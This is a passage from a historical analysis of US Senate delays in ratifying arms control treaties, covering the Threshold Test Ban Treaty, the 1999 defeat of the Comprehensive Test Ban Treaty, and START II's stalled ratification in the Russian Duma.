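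Reagan abandoned the talks on a complete ban and treated verification of the existing treaties as the first problem to solve. His *Letter to Senate Majority Leader Robert Dole* (Reagan, 1986) lists his offers to Moscow. American officials approached the Soviets three times in 1983. In 1984 Reagan proposed that each country's experts measure a test at the other's site, and in 1985 he invited Soviet experts to Nevada with whatever instruments they wanted. At the end of that year he suggested a meeting of specialists. By his account, the Soviets had not responded constructively to any of these efforts. They were campaigning for a complete ban at the time and may have seen little point in more precise measurements of tests they wanted to stop.

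Meanwhile, pressure to ratify was growing in Congress, though mostly in the House, which has no vote on treaties. On February 26, 1986, the House passed a resolution calling for immediate ratification of both treaties, with no change to their verification terms, and for new talks on a complete ban. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* (1985) had described that resolution as asking the President to submit the treaties to the Senate. Ford had already done so nine years earlier, but the mistake is understandable because in practice the next step was up to the President. Reagan opposed the resolution. The Republican-majority Senate also urged him in 1986 to reopen talks on a complete ban, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1986 Scorecard Vote* (1986).

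The Soviet position began to shift that summer. Reagan (1986) told Congress that American and Soviet experts had met in Geneva from July 25 to August 1. They met twice more before the end of the year. Reagan also told Gorbachev that if the two countries first fixed the verification of the existing treaties and then ratified them, the United States would negotiate further limits on testing as part of a program to reduce nuclear weapons.

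### A request for a vote that would settle nothing

On January 13, 1987, Reagan finally asked the Senate to consent to both treaties and, in the same resolution, to forbid him to ratify them until he had met two conditions (Reagan Library, 1987). He would first have to certify that the Soviet Union had agreed to have yields measured directly at the test site, and then win the Senate's consent to those new agreements as well. Ratifying without such terms, he wrote, would be "contrary to the national security interests of the United States".

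The Senate would therefore have voted twice, and the first vote would have brought nothing into force. The arrangement helped Reagan by answering the demands in Congress for action, and it would have put the Senate formally behind his bargaining position in Geneva.

Democrats had just taken control of the Senate, and their leadership wanted to move quickly. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1987), the leadership predicted votes in the last week of January or the first week of February. The committee opened hearings on the day of Reagan's message and approved both treaties on February 27, with a reservation and a declaration. They became the first two items on the Senate's treaty calendar. The U.S. Senate's calendar for October 21, 1988, nearly twenty months later, still lists them first and second. When that Congress ended, both treaties went back to the committee.

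A vote would have changed little. Reagan would have refused to ratify the treaties without his condition, and with it they would still have had to wait for Moscow. The failure to vote is still the best single piece of evidence that the Senate caused the delay, because this was the only time before 1990 that the treaties reached the floor. But from November 1987 the two governments were also negotiating new protocols that would need their own Senate vote, which gave Senate leaders a reason to put off a floor fight.

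### Measuring the explosion from the next hole

Reagan wanted to use a method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius Versus Time Experiments). It measures the shock wave close to the explosion, before the wave has traveled through miles of unfamiliar rock.

1. The testing country places its nuclear device at the bottom of a shaft. Drillers make a second hole close by, and the visiting team lowers a coaxial cable into it.
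2. Equipment on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their reflections, which gives the cable's length.
3. When the device explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. The pulses now reflect from the point where the crushing has reached, so the cable appears to get shorter.
4. The rate of shortening gives the speed of the shock wave. An ordinary sound wave travels at the same speed whatever produced it, but at the extreme temperature and pressure near a nuclear explosion, a larger yield drives a faster wave. Analysts can therefore work back from the speed to the yield.

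Reagan told the Senate that the goal was to measure a test's yield to within about 30 percent, or 45 kilotons for a test at the limit. That would expose a test of twice the permitted size but not a small breach. However, each country had to let the other's specialists work beside a live nuclear test. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence worried about spying and said in September 1990 that no agency had yet completed a full assessment of the risk.

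To find out whether the method would work in practice, each country let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Both governments were satisfied with the results, which also gave American seismologists an independent yield measurement for calibrating their estimates of Soviet tests. Under the 1974 protocol, they would have had to rely on yields reported by the Soviet government.

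The United States had chosen the experiment to show how well the two countries could police the limit, but the test may itself have exceeded it. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side, said in a 2005 interview that the Nevada explosion had reached 180 kilotons, which would be a fifth over the limit. Timerbaev, who cites the interview in his PIR Center article, adds that the Americans were upset and asked the Soviets to keep quiet about it.

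The negotiators needed more than twenty further months to finish the protocols, although senators' staff had thought in October 1988 that agreement might come before Reagan left office. The new rules gave each side the right to take on-site shock-wave measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site of any above 35. Each side could also use three seismic stations inside the other's territory. These thresholds were set well below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit to make cheating harder. To hide an illegal test from inspectors, a country would now have to make it look smaller than 35 kilotons instead of just smaller than 150.

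### The second clock: 193 days

Bush and Gorbachev signed the protocols in Washington on June 1, 1990. The Foreign Relations Committee held three days of hearings and approved both treaties on September 14. The full Senate approved each by 98 to 0 on September 25, and they entered into force on December 11.

That is 193 days from the signing of the protocols. If the count had started then, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty would be the third quickest of the nine treaties with Moscow, after the ABM and INF treaties. This count slightly understates the time the Senate took, because some of its work came before the signing. The Intelligence Committee had spent more than two years studying how to monitor the treaties and had commissioned formal briefings in late 1988.

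Even then, the committee did not think verification was perfect. It concluded that the Soviets could still test slightly above the limit without the United States knowing for certain. They might also muffle a 300-kiloton explosion in an enormous underground cavity, though digging one would take years, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and risk discovery. No executive branch witness expected them to try. In 1990, senators accepted verification that could detect cheating on a scale that mattered.

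The United States never used its new right to monitor tests on Soviet territory, because Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in 1991. Soviet teams monitored two American tests under the treaty before US testing stopped in 1992.

### Keeping to the limit in the meantime

In 1976, with ratification already looking doubtful, the US and Soviet governments separately announced that they would keep to the 150-kiloton limit until the treaty was in force. Both largely kept to it for more than fourteen years.

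Each announcement was only a statement of intent, and either government could have withdrawn its own. Ifft compares the arrangement to provisional application, but it was looser than the kind that states agree to under the Vienna Convention. The arrangement also left out the data exchange. Ifft calls the result "bizarre" because both sides accepted the limit without the verification that everyone had considered essential.

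The two governments did keep asking each other about suspicious tests. A 1985 document in Timerbaev's possession lists 13 American inquiries to Moscow since 1976 and eight Soviet inquiries to Washington since 1978. He says both governments made them quietly and none led to a serious dispute, in sharp contrast to the public accusations in Washington.

As far as the Intelligence Committee could tell in 1990, the arrangement had prevented any major breach. The treaty's main practical benefit, an end to very large underground tests, had therefore come years before the treaty was binding. This probably helped prolong the wait, because a President who left the treaty unratified still had the limit, though not the data exchange or the legal obligation.

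### Was it the Senate's fault?

Those who took part disagree about who was responsible for the delay. Timerbaev blames the Senate, writing that even intrusive monitoring did not satisfy it. Ifft refers more vaguely to "political factors". According to the Intelligence Committee, the Senate withheld its consent because successive administrations judged that they could not verify the treaty with confidence and concern about Soviet violations grew.

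The argument that the Senate caused the delay depends mostly on votes that never took place. A two-thirds majority would have been hard to win, because the treaty had few enthusiasts and suspicion of Soviet cheating was growing. Ratification already looked difficult in 1976, before Carter took office, and the prospect of defeat could have kept the treaty in committee without any senator voting against it. The eventual 98–0 vote came after the Soviet Union had opened its test site to American scientists and the Cold War had largely ended, so it is weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted in 1977 or 1982.

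Still, the dates better support the other reading. From Reagan's inauguration until the new protocols, the White House was not prepared to ratify the treaty as it stood, so even a unanimous Senate could not have brought it into force. That period lasted 3,419 days, or 57 percent of the total wait. The first two years, another 13 percent, were spent on the companion treaty.

It is harder to say whether verification justified the Reagan-era delay. The uncertainty was real, and the Intelligence Committee later agreed that it justified negotiating stricter terms. But part of it came from an overestimate that British seismologists had already identified, and earlier ratification would have produced data to help correct it. The demand for better verification also suited people who opposed any limit that might lead to a complete ban. Reagan may have sincerely wanted better verification and also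 opposed such limits, and the record does not show which view caused the delay.

Fear of the Senate could therefore have mattered most during Carter's four years, because Carter, unlike Reagan, had no fundamental objection to limiting tests. But his administration wanted a more ambitious treaty, so it would have had reason to let this one wait even if Senate approval had required only a simple majority. A different legal form would not have helped much in the 1980s either, because Reagan could have refused to conclude an executive agreement for the same reasons he refused to ratify the treaty.

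## Held in committee, then voted down: the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

For much of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's time in the Senate, the President did not want a vote on it. President Clinton did want a vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size, but Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, held no hearings on it for two years. The Senate then took twelve days to defeat the treaty in October 1999.

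### What a committee chair can ask for

A chair who dislikes a treaty can stall it without arguing against it by leaving it off the committee's schedule. The chair can also ask the President for a concession in return for scheduling it, even one unrelated to the treaty. The full Senate can override the chair, but the majority leader, who controls the floor, belongs to the chair's party.

When Helms became chair in January 1995, the Chemical Weapons Convention had been before the Senate for more than a year. He used his hold on it to bargain with the administration over other matters, chiefly his plan to close the independent foreign affairs agencies and move their work into the State Department. In April 1997, less than a week before the Senate voted, the administration announced that two of them, the arms control agency and the information agency, would merge into the department. The administration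 had also negotiated about two dozen conditions with Republican leaders to satisfy skeptical senators.

The Senate approved the convention by 74 to 26. Democrats held 45 seats, so at least 29 Republicans voted for it, including the majority leader, Trent Lott of Mississippi. The administration's concessions to Helms had secured a Senate vote, but he still voted against the convention.

The convention's supporters could also point to a deadline, since it was about to enter into force with or without the United States. The test ban treaty, by contrast, cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it, so the Senate never faced a deadline. American negotiators indicated in June 1996 that they could accept a formula of this kind.

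Approving the convention also hurt the test ban. Conservatives were furious with Lott for supporting the convention, and he repeatedly told Democrats that he would not put himself in that position again.

### Two years without a hearing

Clinton was the first world leader to sign the test ban, on September 24, 1996, and he sent it to the Senate 363 days later. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and, once it is in force, on-site inspections of suspicious events. The United States planned to maintain its weapons through "stockpile stewardship", a program costing $4.5 billion a year that uses warhead inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulation instead of test explosions.

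In January 1998 Helms told Clinton that he would hold no hearings until the administration submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the 1997 agreements on missile defenses. This demand was much harder to meet than the last one. Few senators supported the Kyoto Protocol, and the administration was withholding the missile-defense agreements until the Russian parliament approved START II, so hearings on the test ban in effect depended on that vote.

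The administration did little to break the deadlock. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, the national security staff were busy winning Senate approval for NATO enlargement, and then came Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo. Clinton had appointed a coordinator for the NATO campaign but never did so for the test ban. White House staff also kept quiet because private bargaining had won over Republicans on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they feared that a loud public campaign would turn the test ban into a party issue.

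On July 20, 1999, all 45 Senate Democrats, impatient with the delay, signed a letter asking for hearings on the treaty and for the Senate to consider it before an international conference on it in October. Helms suggested to one of them, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, that he write to the President and ask for the other two agreements.

### From the demand for a vote to the vote

On September 8 Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's business until the treaty reached the floor. He did not know that Republican opponents were already counting votes. Since the spring, Jon Kyl of Arizona and a few colleagues had been approaching Republican senators, avoiding any who might give the effort away. They prepared briefing books and arranged meetings with former defense secretaries and weapons scientists. Kyl later said that by September 14 he had commitments from 34 senators to vote against the treaty,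 enough to block it. By the end of the month he had 42.

On September 22 Democratic leaders met Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, and agreed to propose a nonbinding resolution calling for the Senate to start considering the treaty and to vote by March 31, 2000. They discussed whether Lott might call a quick vote instead and thought it unlikely. On September 29 Lott proposed a vote by October 7 after ten hours of debate, according to *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (1999) by Daryl Kimball, an arms control advocate who supported the treaty. The Democrats refused. On September 30 Helms told the Senate that he was "absolutely astonished" by their refusal (Congressional Record, *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999).

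Lott then offered a little more time, and on Friday, October 1, the Democrats accepted, against the advice of White House staff. They had spent the summer demanding a vote and would have looked foolish turning one down. They also thought the next chance might not come until 2001. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, said that if the treaty was going to die, the world should at least know who had killed it. Some Democrats hoped Republicans would hesitate to vote in public against a treaty that 82 percent of Americans supported in a June poll, and others thought a defeat would make a good election issue.

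The deal was a unanimous-consent agreement, which can set almost any terms for a Senate debate but can be adopted or changed only if no senator objects. This one bypassed the Foreign Relations Committee and allowed a vote as early as October 12. Kimball says it allotted 14 hours for debate, while the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* gives 18. Each party's leader could propose only one amendment to the resolution of ratification, so the administration could not negotiate conditions one by one as it had in 1997. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle of South Dakota, used his to propose six safeguards that Clinton had already promised, such as continued funding for stockpile stewardship.

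By Tuesday, October 5, senators of both parties were telling Clinton that he would lose. Daschle and Lott began to discuss a postponement that day. Lott would agree only if Clinton asked for the delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. The administration was still campaigning for the treaty, and committees were rushing through three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee.

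The floor debate opened on October 8. That morning, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany published a joint appeal to the Senate in *The New York Times*, and Clinton publicly joined the calls for delay. On October 11 he requested the delay in writing but would not promise to forgo a vote while he was in office, because the White House thought events abroad might require one. Kimball adds that such a promise might also have weakened the legal argument that the United States, as a signatory, was still bound not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

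On October 12, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote until the next Congress. Daschle offered his own promise in place of Clinton's, that he would not try to reschedule the vote before then unless the international situation changed unexpectedly. Lott tentatively agreed. Then Helms, Kyl and a few others told him they would object to any postponement, and under the consent agreement one objection was enough to block it.

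Without unanimity, the Democrats could avoid a vote on the treaty only by blocking the Senate's return to it. The Senate had turned to other business and needed a majority vote to go back to the treaty, which Lott moved to do on October 13. If five Republicans had joined the 45 Democrats, the motion would have failed on a tie, but none did. The table shows how the parties divided over the two days.

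| | Seats | Asked for delay, Oct. 12 | Voted to return to the treaty, Oct. 13 | Voted for the treaty, Oct. 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45 | 38 | 0 | 44 |
| Republicans | 54 | 24 | 54 | 4 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 55 | 48 |

Twenty-four Republicans had asked for a delay in a letter the day before, but all of them voted to go ahead. The four Republicans who supported the treaty, John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter, also voted to go ahead, although they knew it would lose. John Warner of Virginia, who had helped organize the letter, explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their leader on such a motion.

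That evening the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The Arms Control Association says the 48 votes in favor were 19 short of the 67 needed. Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, voted "present", so if the two-thirds rule counts only yes and no votes, the treaty needed 66 and fell 18 short.

The treaty did not win even a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule did not decide the result. But the rule made Lott's offer safe, because the 42 senators already committed against the treaty were enough to defeat it. If approval had required only a simple majority, he would have needed several more votes to be sure of winning, and might have left the treaty in Helms's committee.

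### The opponents' case

Opponents said they had rejected a bad treaty. Mackubin Owens (1999) sets out their arguments in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*. One argument was that the treaty would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country can build a simple weapon without testing it, and India and Pakistan had tested in 1998 despite the American moratorium. The Senate debate focused more on three other arguments.

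The first concerned aging warheads. The average American warhead was 14 years old, and most had a planned life of 20 years. Their materials change in ways that are hard to predict. Stockpile stewardship would not be fully working for about ten years, so the Senate would be giving up tests before it knew whether stewardship could replace them. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, told senators that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline.

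The directors of the three weapons laboratories strengthened this argument, probably without meaning to. On October 7 they testified that the program was entering "uncharted waters" and might not succeed. When a Democratic senator pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if the program had full funding and the Senate adopted the safeguards. The next day they wrote that they were confident they could maintain the weapons without tests, but opponents were already quoting their doubts.

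Lott and Kyl also cited a 1987 laboratory report, which found that one-third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to deal with problems. Testing had revealed three-quarters of those problems. In its reply, the Arms Control Association cited a 1996 study in which the three laboratories counted some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Tests revealed fewer than 1 percent of them, and only one of the 387 tests since 1970 revealed a flaw caused by age. Engineers found the rest by taking warheads apart and inspecting them.

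The first set of figures counts whole designs, including those with faults from the start, while the second counts individual defects. The newer study is good evidence that explosions are a poor way to find aging, but it does not show whether engineers might need a test explosion to check a major repair. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, told the Foreign Relations Committee that engineers could avoid this problem by remaking parts to the original, tested specifications.

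Later evidence has favored the treaty's supporters on this point. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that the United States did not need nuclear tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable. It reached the same conclusion in 2012, after the country had gone two decades without a test.

The second argument was that nobody could verify a ban on explosions of every size. Below some yield, monitoring stations cannot tell a nuclear test from a small earthquake or chemical explosion. A country can raise that yield by "decoupling", or muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. Clinton's defense secretary, William Cohen, admitted that the United States would not detect every test a country tried to hide.

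Cohen and the military chiefs answered that tests small enough to escape detection would not matter militarily. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, warned that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it did no testing while others tested up to the limit of detection. Much therefore depended on what a weapons designer could learn from a very small explosion, which few senators could judge in a week. In 1990 the Senate had accepted the 150-kiloton limit, although slight breaches might go undetected, because a 160-kiloton test has little advantage over a 150-kiloton one, but it is less obvious that a small secret test has little advantage over no test.

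The third argument was that the ban would be permanent and the treaty allowed no reservations, so the Senate could not consent for a limited period. Supporters pointed to the last of the six safeguards, which said the President would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. Opponents doubted that any President would. Owens cited the ABM Treaty, which still restricted American missile defenses after 27 years although the Soviet Union no longer existed. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, which made his example much weaker.

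The Clinton administration had once shared some of these concerns. In 1994 it proposed a ban that would last only ten years, but it dropped that proposal in January 1995. The Pentagon wanted to allow explosions of up to 500 tons in 1995, but that August the administration announced its support for a complete ban. A weaker treaty might have had a better chance in the Senate, but other countries had strongly opposed the terms that might have reassured Republican senators, so it might never have reached a vote there.

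### The supporters' case

Supporters said the Senate had never properly considered the treaty. Clinton's press secretary, Joe Lockhart, noted that the Foreign Relations Committee had held one day of hearings on the test ban, compared with eight for the ABM Treaty, 23 for the INF Treaty and 19 for START I.

They blamed party politics for the haste. Kimball writes that Lott treated the treaty like a domestic bill, uniting his party against the President and pressing individual senators to conform. In his view, the vote may have had more to do with what senators thought of Clinton after the Monica Lewinsky scandal than with nuclear testing. The vote on Lott's motion supports the charge, because even the treaty's Republican supporters put party loyalty ahead of saving it. Lott denied that politics affected the result.

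Kimball also blames Clinton, and some of the treaty's opponents agree. Clinton made speeches for the treaty in 1998 and early 1999 but began lobbying undecided senators in earnest only after Lott had scheduled the vote. In September the treaty's supporters thought that 20 to 25 senators were undecided and that they needed about 15 of them. By Kyl's count, though, 42 senators were already against the treaty. Apart from those 42 and the 45 Democrats and four Republicans who had favored it, only nine senators were left.

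Opponents had a good reply to complaints about the procedure. Baker Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, points out that supporters had insisted on immediate consideration and that every senator had accepted the consent agreement. He also argues that supporters called the process illegitimate only because they lost. That claim is unfair, because in July the Democrats had asked for "all necessary hearings" before October, and in September they were planning to ask for a vote by the following March. Still, Daschle could have refused Lott's terms, and the October 13 vote required the consent of all 100 senators.

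### What the moderate Republicans' votes show

The vote of Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana is hard for either side to explain. He was a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee and had consistently supported arms control agreements, so if party hostility to arms control explained the result, he should have voted yes. But he announced on or before the first day of debate that he would vote no, arguing that the treaty did not meet the standard of earlier ones.

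In the same statement he criticized the process. "Many senators know little about this treaty," he said, and even those on the national security committees had not paid it much attention. He signed the letter asking for delay, then voted with Lott to go ahead. If his only concern had been the treaty's flaws, he would not have needed more time, though he could also have wanted to spare the United States a public embarrassment. Warner opposed the treaty as written but wanted to avoid a vote because of the message a rejection would send abroad.

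Pete Domenici of New Mexico is better evidence for the supporters. His state is home to two of the three weapons laboratories, and he knew the subject well. In July 1997 he said he was "leaning strongly in support". Two years later he urged Clinton to shelve the treaty and then voted against it, though the text had not changed. Perhaps the directors' testimony persuaded him, or perhaps his party did, but an earlier campaign might have won his vote.

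A few such votes would not have been enough. Even with all 45 Democrats, the treaty needed 22 Republicans, and it had four. Two years earlier, at least 29 Republicans had voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, so 22 was possible for an arms treaty in that Senate. But winning those votes had taken long bargaining and about two dozen conditions. For the test ban to reach 22, some senators who had already promised Kyl their votes would have had to change their minds.

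Party politics best explains why the Senate voted when it did, on such a tight schedule, after a majority of senators had asked to wait. It is a weaker explanation for why Lugar and others like him voted no. Their objections to the treaty seem to have been sincere, and the schedule left no time to find out whether hearings and conditions could have addressed them.

### What the rejection changed

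The treaty stayed with the Senate after its defeat. "Treaties never die," Domenici said afterwards, and this one has been back with the Foreign Relations Committee since that Congress ended. Spring urged senators in 2011 to return it to the President, which would have ended the matter more clearly.

The United States did not resume testing either. Its last test was on September 23, 1992. The moratorium began that year with an ordinary law, which the Senate passed by 55 to 40 and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed. A treaty would have needed 64 of those 95 votes. The law stopped tests for nine months, put strict conditions on later ones and banned them after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested. Clinton extended the pause beyond the nine months. India's tests in 1998 met the law's exception, and the moratorium has since depended on each President's policy.

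The day after the vote, panelists at a press conference, published as the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, warned that China and Russia might resume testing, India and Pakistan might test again, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could start to unravel. Most of this did not happen. Russia ratified the test ban in June 2000, and neither India nor Pakistan has announced a test since 1998. North Korea is the only country that has openly tested in this century. This suggests that the signed treaty and the voluntary moratoriums restrained governments more than either side expected in 1999, although computer simulation and the cost of testing probably helped too.

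The United States did lose the chance to cite its own ratification when pressing other countries to ratify. George W. Bush's administration said in 2001 that it would neither ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty nor resume nuclear testing. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but never brought the treaty to a vote. Donald Trump's first administration ruled out seeking ratification. Joe Biden, who had pressed for a vote in 1999, made no serious attempt as President to build support for one.

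A yes vote in 1999 would not have brought the treaty into force either. It now has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. But nine of the 44 countries whose ratification is required are missing: the United States, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. American ratification might have encouraged China to follow, since Beijing had urged the Senate to set an example, but it is unlikely to have brought in all the others.

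The moratorium itself is now in doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the department does not test nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. Russia has also threatened to resume testing. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that full American tests would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up. The United States has the most to lose from that because it has carried out 1,030 tests, more than half of the world's total.

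The 1999 dispute over verification has also returned. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the northwest. The American nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), says this was a decoupled explosion, the kind the treaty's opponents had warned about. On September 30 the agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect such tests. China and Russia deny testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*), and the data from international monitoring stations are inconclusive.

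If the American accusation is right, it supports the opponents' claim that a country could hide a small test. It also supports the case for bringing the treaty into force, because inspectors could have asked to visit the site soon after the event if the treaty had been in force. Without that right, governments have to arrange site visits themselves. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites.

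## Approved by the Senate but never in force: START II

The Senate approved START II by 87 votes to 4 on January 26, 1996, but the treaty never entered into force. It would have cut each side's long-range nuclear warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500, from the 6,000 that START I allowed. It would also have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Such missiles are tempting targets because one incoming warhead can destroy as many as ten in a single silo, so their owner may feel pressure to fire them before losing them.

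George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow on January 3, 1993. One minor provision, a ban on transferring the heaviest land-based missiles to other countries, applied provisionally from that day. The rest required approval by the Senate and the Russian parliament, then an exchange of instruments of ratification, which never took place.

### Three years in the Senate

Bush sent START II to the Senate in the last week of his presidency. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, *START II Treaty* (1995), lists four days of hearings in May and June 1993 and then none until the end of January 1995. START II could not enter into force before START I, whose own entry into force was in doubt.

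The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four became parties to START I in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, so the treaty now needed five approvals instead of two. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

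Kazakhstan's parliament approved START I in July 1992, and the US Senate did so in October. Russia's parliament followed in November, but on condition that Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had kept their Lisbon promises, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1996). A year later, Ukraine's parliament approved the treaty with conditions that the other parties could not accept. It dropped them after eleven weeks. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on December 5, 1994, and START I entered into force the same day.

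The Senate took another 417 days to vote on START II. The committee held four more days of hearings between January and March 1995 and then did not act for more than eight months, partly because of Helms's dispute with the administration over the foreign affairs agencies. In early December, 37 Democratic senators wrote to the majority leader, Bob Dole, asking for a vote before the end of the year. In the letter, published as *Democrats Urge Senate Vote on START II Before End of Year* (1995), they reminded him that he had cosponsored a resolution in 1993 promising action at "the earliest possible moment". The committee approved the treaty 18 to 0 on December 12.

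The Senate's resolution of ratification, which appears in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II Treaty*, has eight conditions and twelve declarations. None of them required Russia's agreement, but three became important later:

- Any agreement that changed START II, "including the time frame for implementation", should come back to the Senate.
- Ratifying START II would not oblige the United States to accept any change to the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses. The committee explained that Russian officials had hinted at a link between the two treaties and that the US government did not accept one.
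- If START II did not enter into force, the President could not cut American forces below the levels planned under START I without first telling the Senate that the cuts were in the national interest.

Congress later went further and required the United States to keep its forces at START I levels until START II entered into force. Both governments had kept to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit for years before it entered into force, but this law barred the United States from doing the same with START II.

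### Nearly five years in the Duma

Yeltsin sent START II to the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, on June 22, 1995. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) explains that treaties in Russia need a simple majority in each house. The Duma nevertheless took 1,758 days to approve START II, compared with 1,106 for the Senate.

Many deputies thought the treaty was unfair. It banned multiple warheads on land, where Russia had most of its own, but allowed them on submarines, where the United States had most of its. The rules for removing warheads from missiles also favored the Americans. In general, a country could remove no more than four warheads from a missile. Most American land-based missiles with multiple warheads carried three, so the United States could take off two and keep the missile. Most of the Russian ones carried ten, and a missile with six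 warheads left would still have been illegal, so Russia would have had to destroy it. (The treaty made an exception for 105 Russian missiles of one type.)

The chair of the Duma's defense committee, Lev Rokhlin, estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the treaty's limit, at a cost of $40 billion to $50 billion. Without them, Russia might have only about 1,500 warheads by 2010, while the United States could keep 3,500, with perhaps 2,000 more in storage that it could put back on its missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) gives these figures along with the reply from the treaty's supporters. They argued that Russia's old missiles were wearing out and that the factory that had built the largest of them was in newly independent Ukraine. If the Duma rejected START II, Russia's forces would shrink anyway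 while the United States stayed at 6,000 warheads.

Many of the treaty's Russian supporters agreed that it favored the United States, but they hoped to correct that in a START III treaty with lower limits. The Clinton administration would not open formal negotiations on START III until START II was in force. Critics in the Duma feared that Washington would then have little reason to finish the negotiations, leaving Russia with only START II.

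Deputies also objected to American policies that had little to do with the treaty. Many opposed NATO's plan to admit countries in Central and Eastern Europe, which they thought could bring nuclear weapons closer to Russia. In May 1998 the Duma's speaker, Gennady Seleznyov, said Russia would have ratified START II if NATO had not expanded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Growth Blamed for Treaty Inaction*. *Arms Control After START II* (Woolf and Goldman, 2001) suggests that American officials' repeated urging to approve the treaty also convinced many deputies that they could use it as leverage on other issues.

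The Duma came close to debating the treaty three times. In the spring of 1998, its leaders expected a vote by June. Yeltsin then forced deputies to accept his choice of prime minister, and many responded by ignoring his other priorities. Fewer than 50 deputies attended a June meeting about the treaty with the foreign and defense ministers, though organizers had expected more than 150.

By December 1998 Yeltsin had a new prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, whom the left supported. Pikayev (1998) wrote that the rise of his Communist rivals had finally given Yeltsin a real chance of winning the Duma's approval of START II. The Communists first held out for a plan to finance Russia's nuclear forces. Then the Duma postponed its vote after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. It rescheduled the vote for April 2, 1999, but postponed it again after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24.

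The Communists lost ground in parliamentary elections in December 1999, and Yeltsin resigned on New Year's Eve. Vladimir Putin won the presidency in March 2000 and made START II a priority. The Duma approved it on April 14 by 288 to 131.

By then NATO had admitted three new members and bombed Yugoslavia, and START II still banned the same Russian missiles. The one major improvement for Russia was a later deadline, which Putin told deputies would match the planned retirement of the old missiles, but Yeltsin's government had been making the same argument since 1998. The quick approval under Putin suggests that the earlier delay came more from the Duma's quarrel with Yeltsin than from the treaty's terms. The delay also shows that requiring only a simple majority does not make approval quick. The 288 votes in favor were 69 percent of those cast for or against, so START II would have passed even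 under a two-thirds rule.

### An extension that needed another vote

The later deadline came from a protocol that the two governments signed in 1997, because delays had made START II's timetable unworkable. START I gave its parties seven years from entry into force to make their reductions, but START II set a fixed date of January 1, 2003, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls unusual for an arms control treaty. When the two sides signed START II, they had ten years to comply. By 1997 they had fewer than six, and Russia lacked the money to destroy so many missiles that quickly.

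Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on an extension in March 1997. Their governments signed it in New York on September 26, together with several agreements about the ABM Treaty.

| Agreement | What it did | Why it needed the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| START II protocol | Moved the final deadline to December 31, 2007 | It amended START II |
| Succession memorandum | Named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors in the ABM Treaty | The Senate insisted in May 1997 |
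| Two demarcation statements | Separated permitted missile defenses from restricted ones | Clinton promised a vote in 1997 |

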